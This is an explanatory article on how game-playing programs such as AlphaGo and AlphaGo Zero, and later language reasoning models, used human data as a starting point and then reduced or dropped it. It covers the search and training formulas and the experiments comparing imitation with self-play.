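# Starting from human data and later dropping it: from AlphaGo to reasoning models

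## What does it mean to start from human data and later drop it?

A computer program can learn a skill by copying records of people who have it, by trial and error, or by copying first and practising afterwards. The best-known example of copying followed by practice is AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it was trained, first on games between human experts and then on games it played against itself. DeepMind no longer needed the human games by October 2017, when *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced a successor that started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol,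 the winner of 18 international titles.

Nine years after AlphaGo Zero, no leading language model has dropped human data entirely, as that program did. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers now add a large stage of trial and error, which OpenAI credits with teaching its "reasoning models" to reason. But training still starts with an enormous body of human writing. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model learned from more than 10 trillion tokens, including web pages, reference works, source code and text from other AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists similar sources, starting with publicly available information from the internet.

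The tasks are part of the explanation. A game of Go always ends with a winner under the rules, so even two players moving at random produce a result to learn from. Language tasks have no such guarantee. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on training language models in self-generated environments, lists sparse rewards and the open-endedness of language among the obstacles to applying the Go method there. It is hard to discuss how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from knowledge stored in human writing until "human data", "dropped" and "necessary" each have a definite meaning.

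### Basic terms

A *policy* is the part of a system that assigns a probability to each possible next action. An action is a move in Go and a token in a language model, where the whole model serves as the policy. The policy is written π(*a* | *s*), where *s* is the current situation (the stones on the board, or the text so far) and *a* is an action. A *value function*, V(*s*), estimates the expected outcome from *s*. In AlphaGo Zero it ranged from −1, a certain loss for the player about to move, to +1, a certain win.

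*Imitation learning* trains a policy to predict what people did or wrote. For each recorded situation *s*, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the penalty −log π(*a*\* | *s*), where π(*a*\* | *s*) is the probability the model gives to the action *a*\* that the person chose. If the action is writing a word, the penalty is 4.6 when the model gave that word a 1% chance and 0.7 when it gave it a 50% chance. The penalty does not depend on whether the person's choice was good.

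*Pretraining* applies this procedure to a vast collection of text, producing a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* applies it again to a smaller set of chosen examples. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts most language-model training as imitation, including both of these stages. The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) calls pretraining only "arguably" imitative, because a child who imitates can also draw on a social setting, while a model in training has only the tokens. This reservation concerns what imitation is in people, and doesn't change how the models are trained or their dependence on human writing.

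In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the system makes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training raises the probability of whatever scored well. This requires no record of anyone's actions, but the scores have to differ. If every attempt fails, the scores give no direction in which to improve the policy. A *verifiable reward* is a score computed by a fixed check, such as whether the answer matches, the program passes its tests, or a proof checker accepts the proof. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy or earlier version of the system. In recent work with language models, the copy may set the problems instead of playing the other side.

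### Four human inputs

People contribute to a training run in several ways, which the term "human data" tends to lump together. They provide *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of someone doing the task. They also provide the *tasks* the system practises on, such as positions or questions, and a *scoring rule*. Finally, they make *design choices*, such as the network's architecture, the format of its inputs and the training settings.

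To write a demonstration, someone must be able to do the task, but to write a scoring rule they only need to recognise when someone else has done it. Many people who could never find a proof, for example, can run a proof checker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, explains that imitation can teach a model anything people can demonstrate, but not what they can only judge.

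AlphaGo Zero did without demonstrations and generated its own tasks, because every game against itself produced new positions. It kept the other two inputs, which contained human knowledge but no examples of good play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) lists them. The program had the complete rules and a precise convention for counting the final score. Its network had the shape of the 19 × 19 board and an architecture taken from image recognition. The researchers also built in the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar list for AlphaZero, the version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The researchers removed the use of symmetry, which those two games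 lack. But they cut off overlong chess and shogi games and scored them as draws, with a limit based on the length of a typical game.

In language models, a different set of human inputs can be dropped. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. It skipped the supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of reasoning that normally comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model would try. DeepSeek still provided the tasks and the scoring rule. The model practised on mathematics questions with known answers and programming problems with prepared test cases, and it earned a further reward for placing its reasoning between the required markers.

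*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also removes the need for people to supply a list of problems. The method starts with a pretrained model and a single prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. One copy of the model, the proposer, then writes the questions. However, the proposer still learned what an algebra word problem looks like from human text.

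Human data can influence a model through design choices, even when the model isn't trained on it. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from random weights on the output of automatically generated computer programs, with no natural text. But they chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which ones gave the best predictions on a sample of web text and DNA sequences. They acknowledge this as a limited leak. A handful of settings can carry very little information compared with a library of text, but the leak shows that the meaning of "zero data" depends on which inputs are counted.

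Commercial disclosures are often too vague to sort this way. OpenAI reports working with experienced professionals to create "data representing real-world knowledge work" for GPT-6 Astra, which could equally describe finished reports, assignments without answers, or marking guides. A finished report would be a demonstration for the model to copy, whereas an assignment with a marking guide would leave the model to work out its own method.

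### Two senses of "dropped"

Human data can drop out of training in two ways. A later stage may stop using it and carry on from the weights that it shaped, or a new system may never see it. The history of Go contains both. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, used the same network architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but Silver and colleagues started its training with imitation of human play. By the end Master was learning from its own games, with human games still at the root of its weights. AlphaGo Zero started from random numbers. (Master also kept some handcrafted descriptions of the board as inputs, so a contest between the two programs is not a clean measure of what the human games contributed.)

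Reasoning models resemble Master in this respect, whatever their names suggest. The "Zero" in R1-Zero refers to the missing fine-tuning stage, but its base model had already been pretrained. When reinforcement learning began, AlphaGo Zero placed stones at random, while R1-Zero could already read a question and write connected sentences in more than one language. By DeepSeek's measurements, R1-Zero started out solving 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward from the start.

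The phrase "from scratch" is ambiguous in the same way. In the strict sense, which applies to AlphaGo Zero, it means starting from random weights with no human demonstrations. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) uses it for a reasoning model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated material. There it means that the company copied no other developer's model and that the base model saw no worked reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began. Both are real restrictions, but a reader who assumed the strict sense would badly misjudge the experiment.

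Human data can also reach a system indirectly, through the output of other models. The expert examples that developers use for fine-tuning may come from people or, as *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes, from stronger language models following workflows that people designed. Some of GPT-6 Astra's training text came from OpenAI's earlier models. A system trained only on such output would see no text written by people, but the models that produced the output would have learned to write from people. That system should therefore be grouped with those that kept human data when judging whether human data is dispensable.

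### Three strengths of "necessary"

The claim that human data is necessary can mean that nothing else could replace it, even with unlimited computation. This is true for some of the information in a language model. A system that has had no contact with the world could not work out the French word for bread or the date of a particular battle, however long it computed. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts contingent information. They distinguish it from regularities such as repetition and nesting, which appear in many kinds of data and which a system might learn from artificial sequences. They present their method as a way to study those regularities, not to replace natural data. Strictly, it follows only that facts about the world must come from the world. Human writing is the easiest source of them. Cameras and experiments could supply some of the same facts, but only people can supply facts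 about human language and custom.

Go contains no contingent information of this kind. The rules alone determine the best move in every position, and a brute-force search could find it given unlimited computation. In practice there are far too many positions to search, since each of the 361 points on the board can be empty, black or white, which allows up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or roughly 10¹⁷². This is a weaker sense of necessity, in which a substitute for human data exists in principle but would take an unrealistic amount of computation.

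Language models may face that obstacle in learning to reason. Suppose a question has one correct answer, ten tokens long, and an untrained model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, about the size of the one in MAI-Thinking-1. Its chance of earning the reward on a given attempt is about 1 in 10⁵³. Pretraining on human text raises that chance to a workable level. This calculation is crude, because a designer could start with shorter answers or reward partial progress, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining actually helps. But it shows why a model might never start learning, even with a method that is sound in principle.

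The mildest claim is that doing without human data only makes training take longer. Silver and colleagues found this in Go with AlphaGo Zero. Pure reinforcement learning needed "just a few more hours" than training on expert games and reached a much higher level of play. For Go, then, human games were a convenience that a designer with enough computing power could do without.

A single system that succeeds without human data refutes both of the stronger claims for its own task, as AlphaGo Zero did for Go. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence for those claims, because the cause may be the design or the amount of computation. Results also often fail to carry over from one task to another, or from small models to large ones. The models that Cowsik and colleagues trained had fewer than 25 million parameters (another word for weights), so their steady improvement at predicting natural text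 doesn't show what a large model could learn in the same way.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on which claim is true, because human text may contain the results of a vast search that people, and evolution before them, have already carried out. If it does, reaching the same intelligence without human data would take far more resources than training today's models does.

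## What did human games give the first AlphaGo?

Human games taught AlphaGo which moves were worth considering. It could not consider them all, because a Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which allows roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of play. Chess, with about 35 moves per turn over 80 turns, has roughly 10¹²³. No computer could search every sequence in either game, but a chess program can look a few moves ahead and then judge the position largely by counting pieces. Counting stones doesn't work in Go, because the number on the board is a poor guide to who is winning, as Clark and Storkey (2014) explain in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*.

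In the 2016 AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues describe two ways to shrink the search. A value function reduces its depth, because the program can stop after a few moves and estimate the result. A policy reduces its breadth, because the program can concentrate on the likeliest moves. Looking six moves ahead through all 250 options at each turn means examining about 240 trillion sequences, while keeping only ten options leaves a million. But the best move may not be among those ten. AlphaGo's designers limited this risk by ranking the moves instead of deleting any, and they based the ranking on human play.

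### Learning to predict human moves

Researchers had been training programs to guess experts' moves for more than a decade. Clark and Storkey list a network from 2003 that guessed 25% of professionals' moves correctly, one from 2008 that reached 34%, and a pattern-based method from 2013 that reached 41%. The test games differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. These programs played badly, and GNU Go, a traditional program with no neural network, consistently beat the 2003 network. Clark and Storkey's own network had more layers, reached 44.4%, and consistently beat GNU Go without looking ahead.

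Better prediction continued to bring better play. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks of several sizes on the same games. A small three-layer network predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3.4% of its games against GNU Go, while a twelve-layer network predicted 55.2% and won 97.2%. For comparison, one of the researchers, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, guessed about 52% of the moves in a sample. Many positions offer several reasonable moves, and experts differ in which they choose. The expert's move was among the twelve-layer network's ten most likely moves 94% of the time, so a search could focus on a short list and rarely miss the expert's move.

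AlphaGo's imitation network had 13 layers. It learned from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games, played on the KGS Go server by people ranked 6 to 9 dan. Its input was a stack of 48 grids the size of the board. Most of them described the position in terms of the rules, such as where the stones were and how many empty points surrounded each group. A few contained simple Go knowledge, such as whether a "ladder", a common capturing sequence, would succeed. As in any imitation learning, each update to the weights σ favoured the human move *a* in position *s*:

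Δσ ∝ ∂ log *p*σ(*a* | *s*) / ∂σ

Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of moves in games not used for training, but AlphaGo played its matches with a smaller network that predicted 55.4%. The more accurate version averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took more than ten times as long. It won 69% of games against the smaller network when each played its most likely move without searching. When both guided a search, it won only 5%, because its search had time for far fewer evaluations.

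Later experiments suggest that strong players choose their moves partly by calculation, and that a network predicting those moves without search recovers only some of the results. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combined imitation with search in chess and Go, penalising the search for straying far from the imitation policy. The combination played better than imitation alone and also predicted human moves better. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) added a chess engine's evaluations to a human-imitation network, which raised prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in fast online chess between players rated above 3000.

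### From copying moves to winning games

The strength of a network trained by imitation also depends on whom it copies. Maddison and colleagues gave their network the rank of the player who made each move as an input, then set that input to a chosen rank when the network played. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games with the rank set to 1 dan and 68% with it set to 9 dan.

In the next stage of AlphaGo's training, the goal changed from predicting moves to winning games. Silver and colleagues copied the imitation network's weights into a second network of the same design, then trained it by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponent kept the network from specialising in beating only its latest version. At the end of each game, every move received a score *z* of +1 if the player who made it had won and −1 if that player had lost. The update to the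 weights, now called ρ, was:

Δρ ∝ *z* · ∂ log *p*ρ(*a* | *s*) / ∂ρ

This formula is almost the same as the one for imitation, but *a* is now the network's own move, and the result of the game determines whether that move becomes more or less probable. Bad moves in won games also become more probable, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins, so their gains accumulate.

After one day of self-play, about 1.3 million games, the RL network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. It had the same design and had started from the imitation network's weights, so the gain came from self-play. Without lookahead, the RL network also won 85% of games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulated games before each move. Maddison and colleagues' imitation network had won 11% against Pachi. These results show how much self-play added to imitation, but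 not how well a network with random starting weights would have played after the same day of training.

The last stage trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. There were too few human games to do this well. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so 30 million positions from 160,000 games contain only 160,000 separate results. The network memorised these results, and its mean squared error (the average squared gap between the predicted and actual result) was 0.19 on the games it had trained on but 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then generated more than 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, a sign that the network was learning patterns that held in new games.

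Human results could still be useful despite the memorising. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained a later network on the KGS games and avoided the problem. That network predicted both moves and results, and its training gave the results only a small weight. The self-play data also had some human influence, because the imitation network played each game up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random legal move, and the RL network played the rest. The researchers used this mixture to make the positions more varied.

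### How human moves steered the search

During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks through Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. In each simulation, the program works its way down the tree, picking at every step the move with the highest total of two numbers:

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

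*Q* is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that passed through the move. The bonus *u* encourages exploration. *N* is the number of times the search has already tried the move. *P* is the probability that the imitation network gives the move, so the choices of KGS players influenced every step of the search.

When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo took the value network's estimate of the position and also played a quick simulated game to the end, called a rollout. A simple pattern-matcher, trained on 8 million positions from human games on another server, Tygem, chose the moves in rollouts. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but picked a move in 2 millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the full network. AlphaGo averaged the two evaluations and used the result to update *Q* for every move along the path. When its time ran out, it played the move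 the search had visited most.

Suppose the imitation network gives one move a probability of 0.4 and another 0.01. At the start, the favoured move's bonus is 40 times as large. After 39 visits it has shrunk to 0.4/40 = 0.01, which equals the other move's bonus if the search hasn't tried that move yet. The full formula also multiplies *u* by a constant and by the square root of the total number of visits to all moves from that position, but these factors are the same for both moves, so the comparison still holds. As the search continues, the growing square root raises the bonus of a move it hasn't tried until it eventually tries it. If the favoured move leads to poor evaluations, its *Q* falls and the search turns to alternatives sooner. Human data therefore determined where the search looked first, but the evaluations had a growing influence on which move AlphaGo played.

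| Component | What it learned from | Use during a match |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | Human games on KGS | Supplied *P* |
| Rollout policy | Human games on Tygem | Played simulated games to the end |
| RL network | Self-play, starting from the imitation network's weights | None |
| Value network | Self-play, with openings by the imitation network | Estimated who would win |

Good guidance can improve a search far more than extra computation. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) tested a similar bonus in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Search guided by a network won 97% of games against the same search without guidance, whereas doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search produced a win rate of only 56%. The network had learned by copying the choices of a tree search, so useful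 guidance doesn't have to come from human games.

### Why the weaker network was the better guide

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo performed better when *P* came from the imitation network, even though the RL network was a much stronger player. They tentatively suggested that this was because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, worked better when trained on the RL network's games than on the imitation network's.

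The bonus formula shows why diversity could matter. In some positions, the obvious move has a hidden flaw and a second move is correct. If a network gives these moves probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the second move's bonus overtakes the first's after two visits to the first move. If a more confident network gives them 0.97 and 0.001, that takes about 970 visits. Without search, the difference has no effect because both networks play the obvious move. A search can correct the mistake, but only if it reaches the second move in time.

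This explanation is plausible but unproven. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the choice of the weaker network surprising and says that the reasons need more work. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) offers some support from other board games. It compared a policy that copied the full spread of moves explored by a search with one trained only to pick strong moves. The more selective policy spread its probability over fewer moves and won more games when playing alone, but it was often slightly less useful as a rollout policy inside a search. In Knightthrough, the search won 63.0% of its games against a standard opponent when it used the selective policy and 76.5% when it used the exploratory one, though in Othello the two did equally well.

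That experiment is only indirect evidence, because it tested rollouts, while AlphaGo's finding was about choosing moves within the tree. It also used no human games. The more varied policy learned its variety from a search, which suggests that human play was a convenient source of diversity for AlphaGo but not the only possible one. Loss of variety has since become a concern in language models trained with reinforcement learning.

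### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

To measure what each component contributed, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. They rated the versions on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning 79% of games. The complete program on a single machine scored 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without rollouts and 2,077 without the imitation network, so the guide learned from human moves made the largest difference. But that last version still had a cruder guide, a fast pattern-based policy similar to the one used in rollouts. The test therefore shows the value of a better guide, but not how AlphaGo would have performed with an equally large network trained without human games.

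The version that played Fan Hui, which DeepMind later called AlphaGo Fan, ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It won the formal match 5–0, though Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games. In March 2016, a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.

The Lee Sedol match showed that the search could override the probabilities learned from human games. Google estimated that a human player would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. If *P* was that low, a rival move with a probability of 0.4 would have kept a larger bonus until its 3,999th visit, so the search must have found strong evidence for the unlikely move to choose it. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same estimated probability. AlphaGo then made a mistake, according to commentators quoted in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), and Lee won the game.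 A search guided by human habits would have been slow to examine such a move, which may be why AlphaGo was unprepared for it. Other weaknesses in its evaluation could also have caused the mistake.

By then DeepMind had already reduced the role of human games. AlphaGo Fan's value network had learned from games in which the RL network played without lookahead. For AlphaGo Lee, the researchers used fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search. They repeated the process several times, so that each improved value network helped produce better games for training the next. AlphaGo Lee's rating was 3,739, compared with 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, but it also had larger networks, longer training and faster hardware, so the new value training was not the only reason for the gain. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes this repeated training as an initial step towards learning without human games.

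## How did AlphaGo Zero learn without human games?

AlphaGo Zero learned by imitating its own search. On every move of a practice game, the program looked ahead and usually found a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. Training then taught the network to favour that move without looking ahead. The improved network guided the next search, which found still stronger moves for the network to learn. This loop replaced the human games that the first AlphaGo had needed to learn which moves to consider.

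### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero used one network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. For any position *s*, it produced *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate between −1 and +1 of the game's result. Its input was also simplified from 48 grids to 17, which showed only the stones on the board, their positions over the previous seven turns, and whose turn it was.

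Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, which took about 0.4 seconds. The search used *p* to choose which moves to explore and *v* to evaluate new positions, with no rollouts. Each move's share of the visits became its search probability, π. For example, a move that received 1,120 of the 1,600 visits had a search probability of 0.7. (The first section used π for any policy, but here it means only the output of the search, and the network's own policy is *p*.)

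These probabilities were usually better than the network's own, because the search had shifted visits away from moves that led to poor evaluations. In a tournament Silver and colleagues held between finished programs, the final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search.

The program played both sides of each practice game. For the first 30 moves it chose at random in proportion to π, which kept the games varied, and after that it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, so that it would sometimes try moves the network had dismissed. When the game ended, every position in it received a result *z*, which was +1 if the player about to move had gone on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce this quantity, called the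 loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The expression (*z* − *v*)² penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the player to move won and the network had predicted 0.2, the penalty is 0.64. If it had predicted 0.9, the penalty would be 0.01.

The expression −π · log *p* penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. It multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds the results and reverses the sign. If the search gives three moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the network gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the penalty is 1.14. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network matched the search.

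The last part, *c*‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant, 0.0001. It penalises large weights, which reduces the risk that the network memorises its training games.

If π puts all its probability on one move, the middle expression becomes −log *p* for that move, which is the same penalty used to imitate people. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned by imitation too, but it imitated the results of its own search instead of human moves. In the self-play stage of the first AlphaGo, every move in a game shared a single score of +1 or −1. AlphaGo Zero got more detailed feedback because the search produced a set of recommended moves for each position.

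This process ran continuously on many machines. Training drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games, and after every 1,000 updates the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. The new network took over generating practice games only if it won more than 55% of them. A network that was only as strong as the current best would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time, so the rule kept most networks that were no stronger from generating training data.

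### Why random play was enough to start

At first, the network's weights were random, so its suggestions were worthless and searching with them in the opening revealed little. Near the end of a game, however, simulations reached finished positions, which the program scored exactly using the rules. Each completed game also showed who had actually won from every position in it, even if both sides had played badly.

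Random games of Go can be hard to score because human scoring rules assume that the players have settled the boundaries of their territory before they stop, and random players often haven't. Silver and colleagues therefore used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which gives every final position a definite score, and ended any game that reached 722 moves. White also receives bonus points for moving second, and Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) explain in *ELF OpenGo* that this bonus (most commonly 7.5 points) usually includes a half point to prevent ties.

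*Results*, the log of training runs for Minigo, an open-source project based on AlphaGo Zero, describes the first signs of learning. Since *z* is always +1 or −1, a network that predicts 0 for every position has an average squared error of exactly 1. Minigo's error first fell only to that level, while its move probabilities were already improving. Then the network began to detect what led to wins, and the error dropped below 1.0. The developers considered the earliest games pure noise and removed them from the training data as quickly as they could.

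Self-play also kept the task at the right difficulty, because the opponent improved at the same rate as the network. A random network trained against AlphaGo Lee would have lost every game. Every position would have been labeled −1, so the network would have learned to predict a loss from all of them, and its predictions would not have helped the search choose between moves. In self-play, one side wins and the other loses at any level of skill, so the network can keep learning which positions are better.

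Silver and colleagues published games from several stages of training. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence and could judge which groups of stones would survive. It also found many joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study. At 10 hours it preferred a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played a sequence common among professionals, which it later replaced with a previously unknown variation.

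AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Ladders are among the first things a human player learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. When Tian and colleagues reproduced the method, their program was also slow to learn moves that depend on long lookahead, and it never fully mastered ladders. A few human examples might have helped, though the Minigo developers later fixed the problem in their own program by changing a search setting.

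Two approaches can shorten the slow early phase of training without human games. Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, strengthened the search early in training, for example by bringing back rollouts while the network was still weak. Most of their changes improved play in three small board games. The other approach is to start practice games near the end, where the result is easier to work out, and gradually move the starting position back towards the opening. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reports that this approach sped up training in earlier work, particularly in the early phases.

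Tian and colleagues found that their network learned good middle-game and endgame moves at nearly the same rate, even though that success might suggest that knowledge spreads backwards from the end of the game. One possible reason is that a network applies what it learns to many similar positions at once, so it doesn't have to work backwards one move at a time.

Self-play alone doesn't guarantee strong play. Two earlier Go programs that learned from self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse* (Czech, 2019) describes one way self-play can fail. Each new network may learn to exploit the previous one's weaknesses without becoming stronger overall, as in a cycle of rock-paper-scissors. AlphaGo Zero's training on several hundred thousand recent games and its 55% rule both offered some protection against this. Silver and colleagues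 reported smooth progress, but Tian and colleagues, who didn't use the 55% rule, found that their program's strength against other opponents varied considerably during training.

### How strong it became

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero outperformed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72, under the same time limits as the match against Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

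A second run used a network with twice as many layers and generated 29 million games over about 40 days. The finished program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The table compares the ratings of the four versions.

| Program | Start of training | Handcrafted inputs and rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Yes | 4,858 |
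| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Random weights | No | 5,185 |

Tian and colleagues confirmed that the method worked outside DeepMind. They trained a network from random weights on about 20 million games of self-play, using 2,000 graphics processors. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and the new network was about 150 Elo points stronger than that prototype.

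The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded from AlphaGo Zero that programs based on reinforcement learning could perform much better than those relying on human expertise, in a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues measured the difference by training several designs on the same self-play games. Replacing the old layers with residual ones, which make very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point advantage should win about 999 games in 1,000, so the new design alone could have produced a lopsided match.

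### The comparison with human games

Silver and colleagues removed that difference by giving the later network they trained on the KGS games the same design as AlphaGo Zero. It used much the same loss, with π set to 1 for the move the person had played. The resulting program was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book that examines the published graphs, puts the crossover at about 20 hours and says that the imitation program levelled off at a rating of around 3,500.

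The imitation network remained better at predicting human moves. It correctly predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS games not used in its training. On professional games it predicted 54.3%, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. However, the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

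In this experiment, learning from self-play clearly beat imitating human games, but the imitation network had no self-play training. The first AlphaGo had already shown that a network trained on human games improved quickly once it began playing itself, so an imitation-only network isn't the best use of human data.

The comparison also measures time in hours, which hides much of the computation. While AlphaGo Zero was catching up, many machines were generating practice games that the imitation network did not need. At 0.4 seconds per move and 150 moves per game, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take more than nine years. To finish in three days, roughly a thousand games must have been in progress at once. Tian and colleagues note that the AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't say how many machines were used, and they suspect that self-play took more computation than any other part of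 training.

### A human start followed by the same practice

A better test would train two copies of the same program with identical reinforcement learning, one starting from human games and the other from random weights. The comparison between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero came close to this, but Master had handcrafted inputs and rollouts as well as a human start, so its 89–11 loss to Zero doesn't show what the human start contributed.

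Minigo's developers ran a test closer to the ideal one. Most of their runs started from random weights, but in a run called v13 they first trained the network on professional games and then continued with self-play. The network started out much stronger and chose openings like those of human professionals. During self-play it dropped some common human openings and adopted ones typical of self-taught programs. It never became as strong as the best networks from v10 and v12, two earlier runs without human games.

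The head start therefore didn't lead to a stronger program, but this result doesn't show that human games caused the lower peak. The developers ran the experiment only once and changed other settings between runs. Strength also varied widely between runs. The developers considered v12's small advantage over the other runs to be within the normal variation, and v13's small disadvantage could be too.

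After v13, the developers also discovered a more serious problem with the comparison: Minigo's search treated untried moves differently from AlphaGo Zero's. Minigo scored such a move as about equal to the current position, whereas AlphaGo Zero scored it as a loss. When the developers changed this setting during the next run, the network became much stronger and could read ladders consistently for the first time. This one setting made a much clearer difference than starting from professional games, and nobody knows how v13 would have turned out with the corrected search.

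Users of Leela Chess Zero, an early self-taught chess program, debated the same question on an online forum. One asked why the program shouldn't start from high-quality games to save time. Halbersma replied in *LCZero update (2)* that human play seemed to contain biases that slowed later progress. Another user objected that random play was much further from perfect play than human play was, so its errors should be harder to correct. A third answered that human errors might all point in the same direction and leave the network stuck with a decent but inferior style. Both arguments are reasonable, but the users offered no experiment to decide between them.

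An early Minigo run suggests that a program can also get stuck on one way of playing without human influence. The run began from random play, yet almost every version of the network favored the same opening move, at the 3-3 point in the corner. The developers wondered whether bugs early in training had created a bias that later noise couldn't correct.

Other projects have combined human games with self-play, but without training a matching program from random weights for comparison. Czech trained a program for crazyhouse, a form of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. It started from human games, then played one million games against itself over 18 days on three graphics processors. It beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, by 61 wins to 36, with 3 draws. The result shows that starting from human games can lead to very strong play on modest hardware, but it doesn't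 show how much longer the program would have needed without them.

A recent chess thesis suggests why expert examples may add little once the self-play loop is running. Rajamäe (2026) let an AlphaZero-style program ask an expert for moves during training. The expert's answers improved the network's move suggestions, but the gain in play was small compared with the effort of asking. Help would have been most useful in the most uncertain positions, but the program chose its moves there largely by its estimates of who was winning, so better suggestions had little effect.

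None of these projects found that starting from human games led to a higher final level of play. Their results support the view that human games give a Go or chess program an early advantage, but that a program trained only by self-play can later catch up. The projects include only one direct comparison, which is not enough to establish how much computation the early advantage saves.

### Was it a blank slate?

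Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate, and listed the few pieces of human knowledge built into it, such as the rules and the board's symmetry. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), argued that even the listed knowledge was too much for a blank slate, and that the list left out the most important items.

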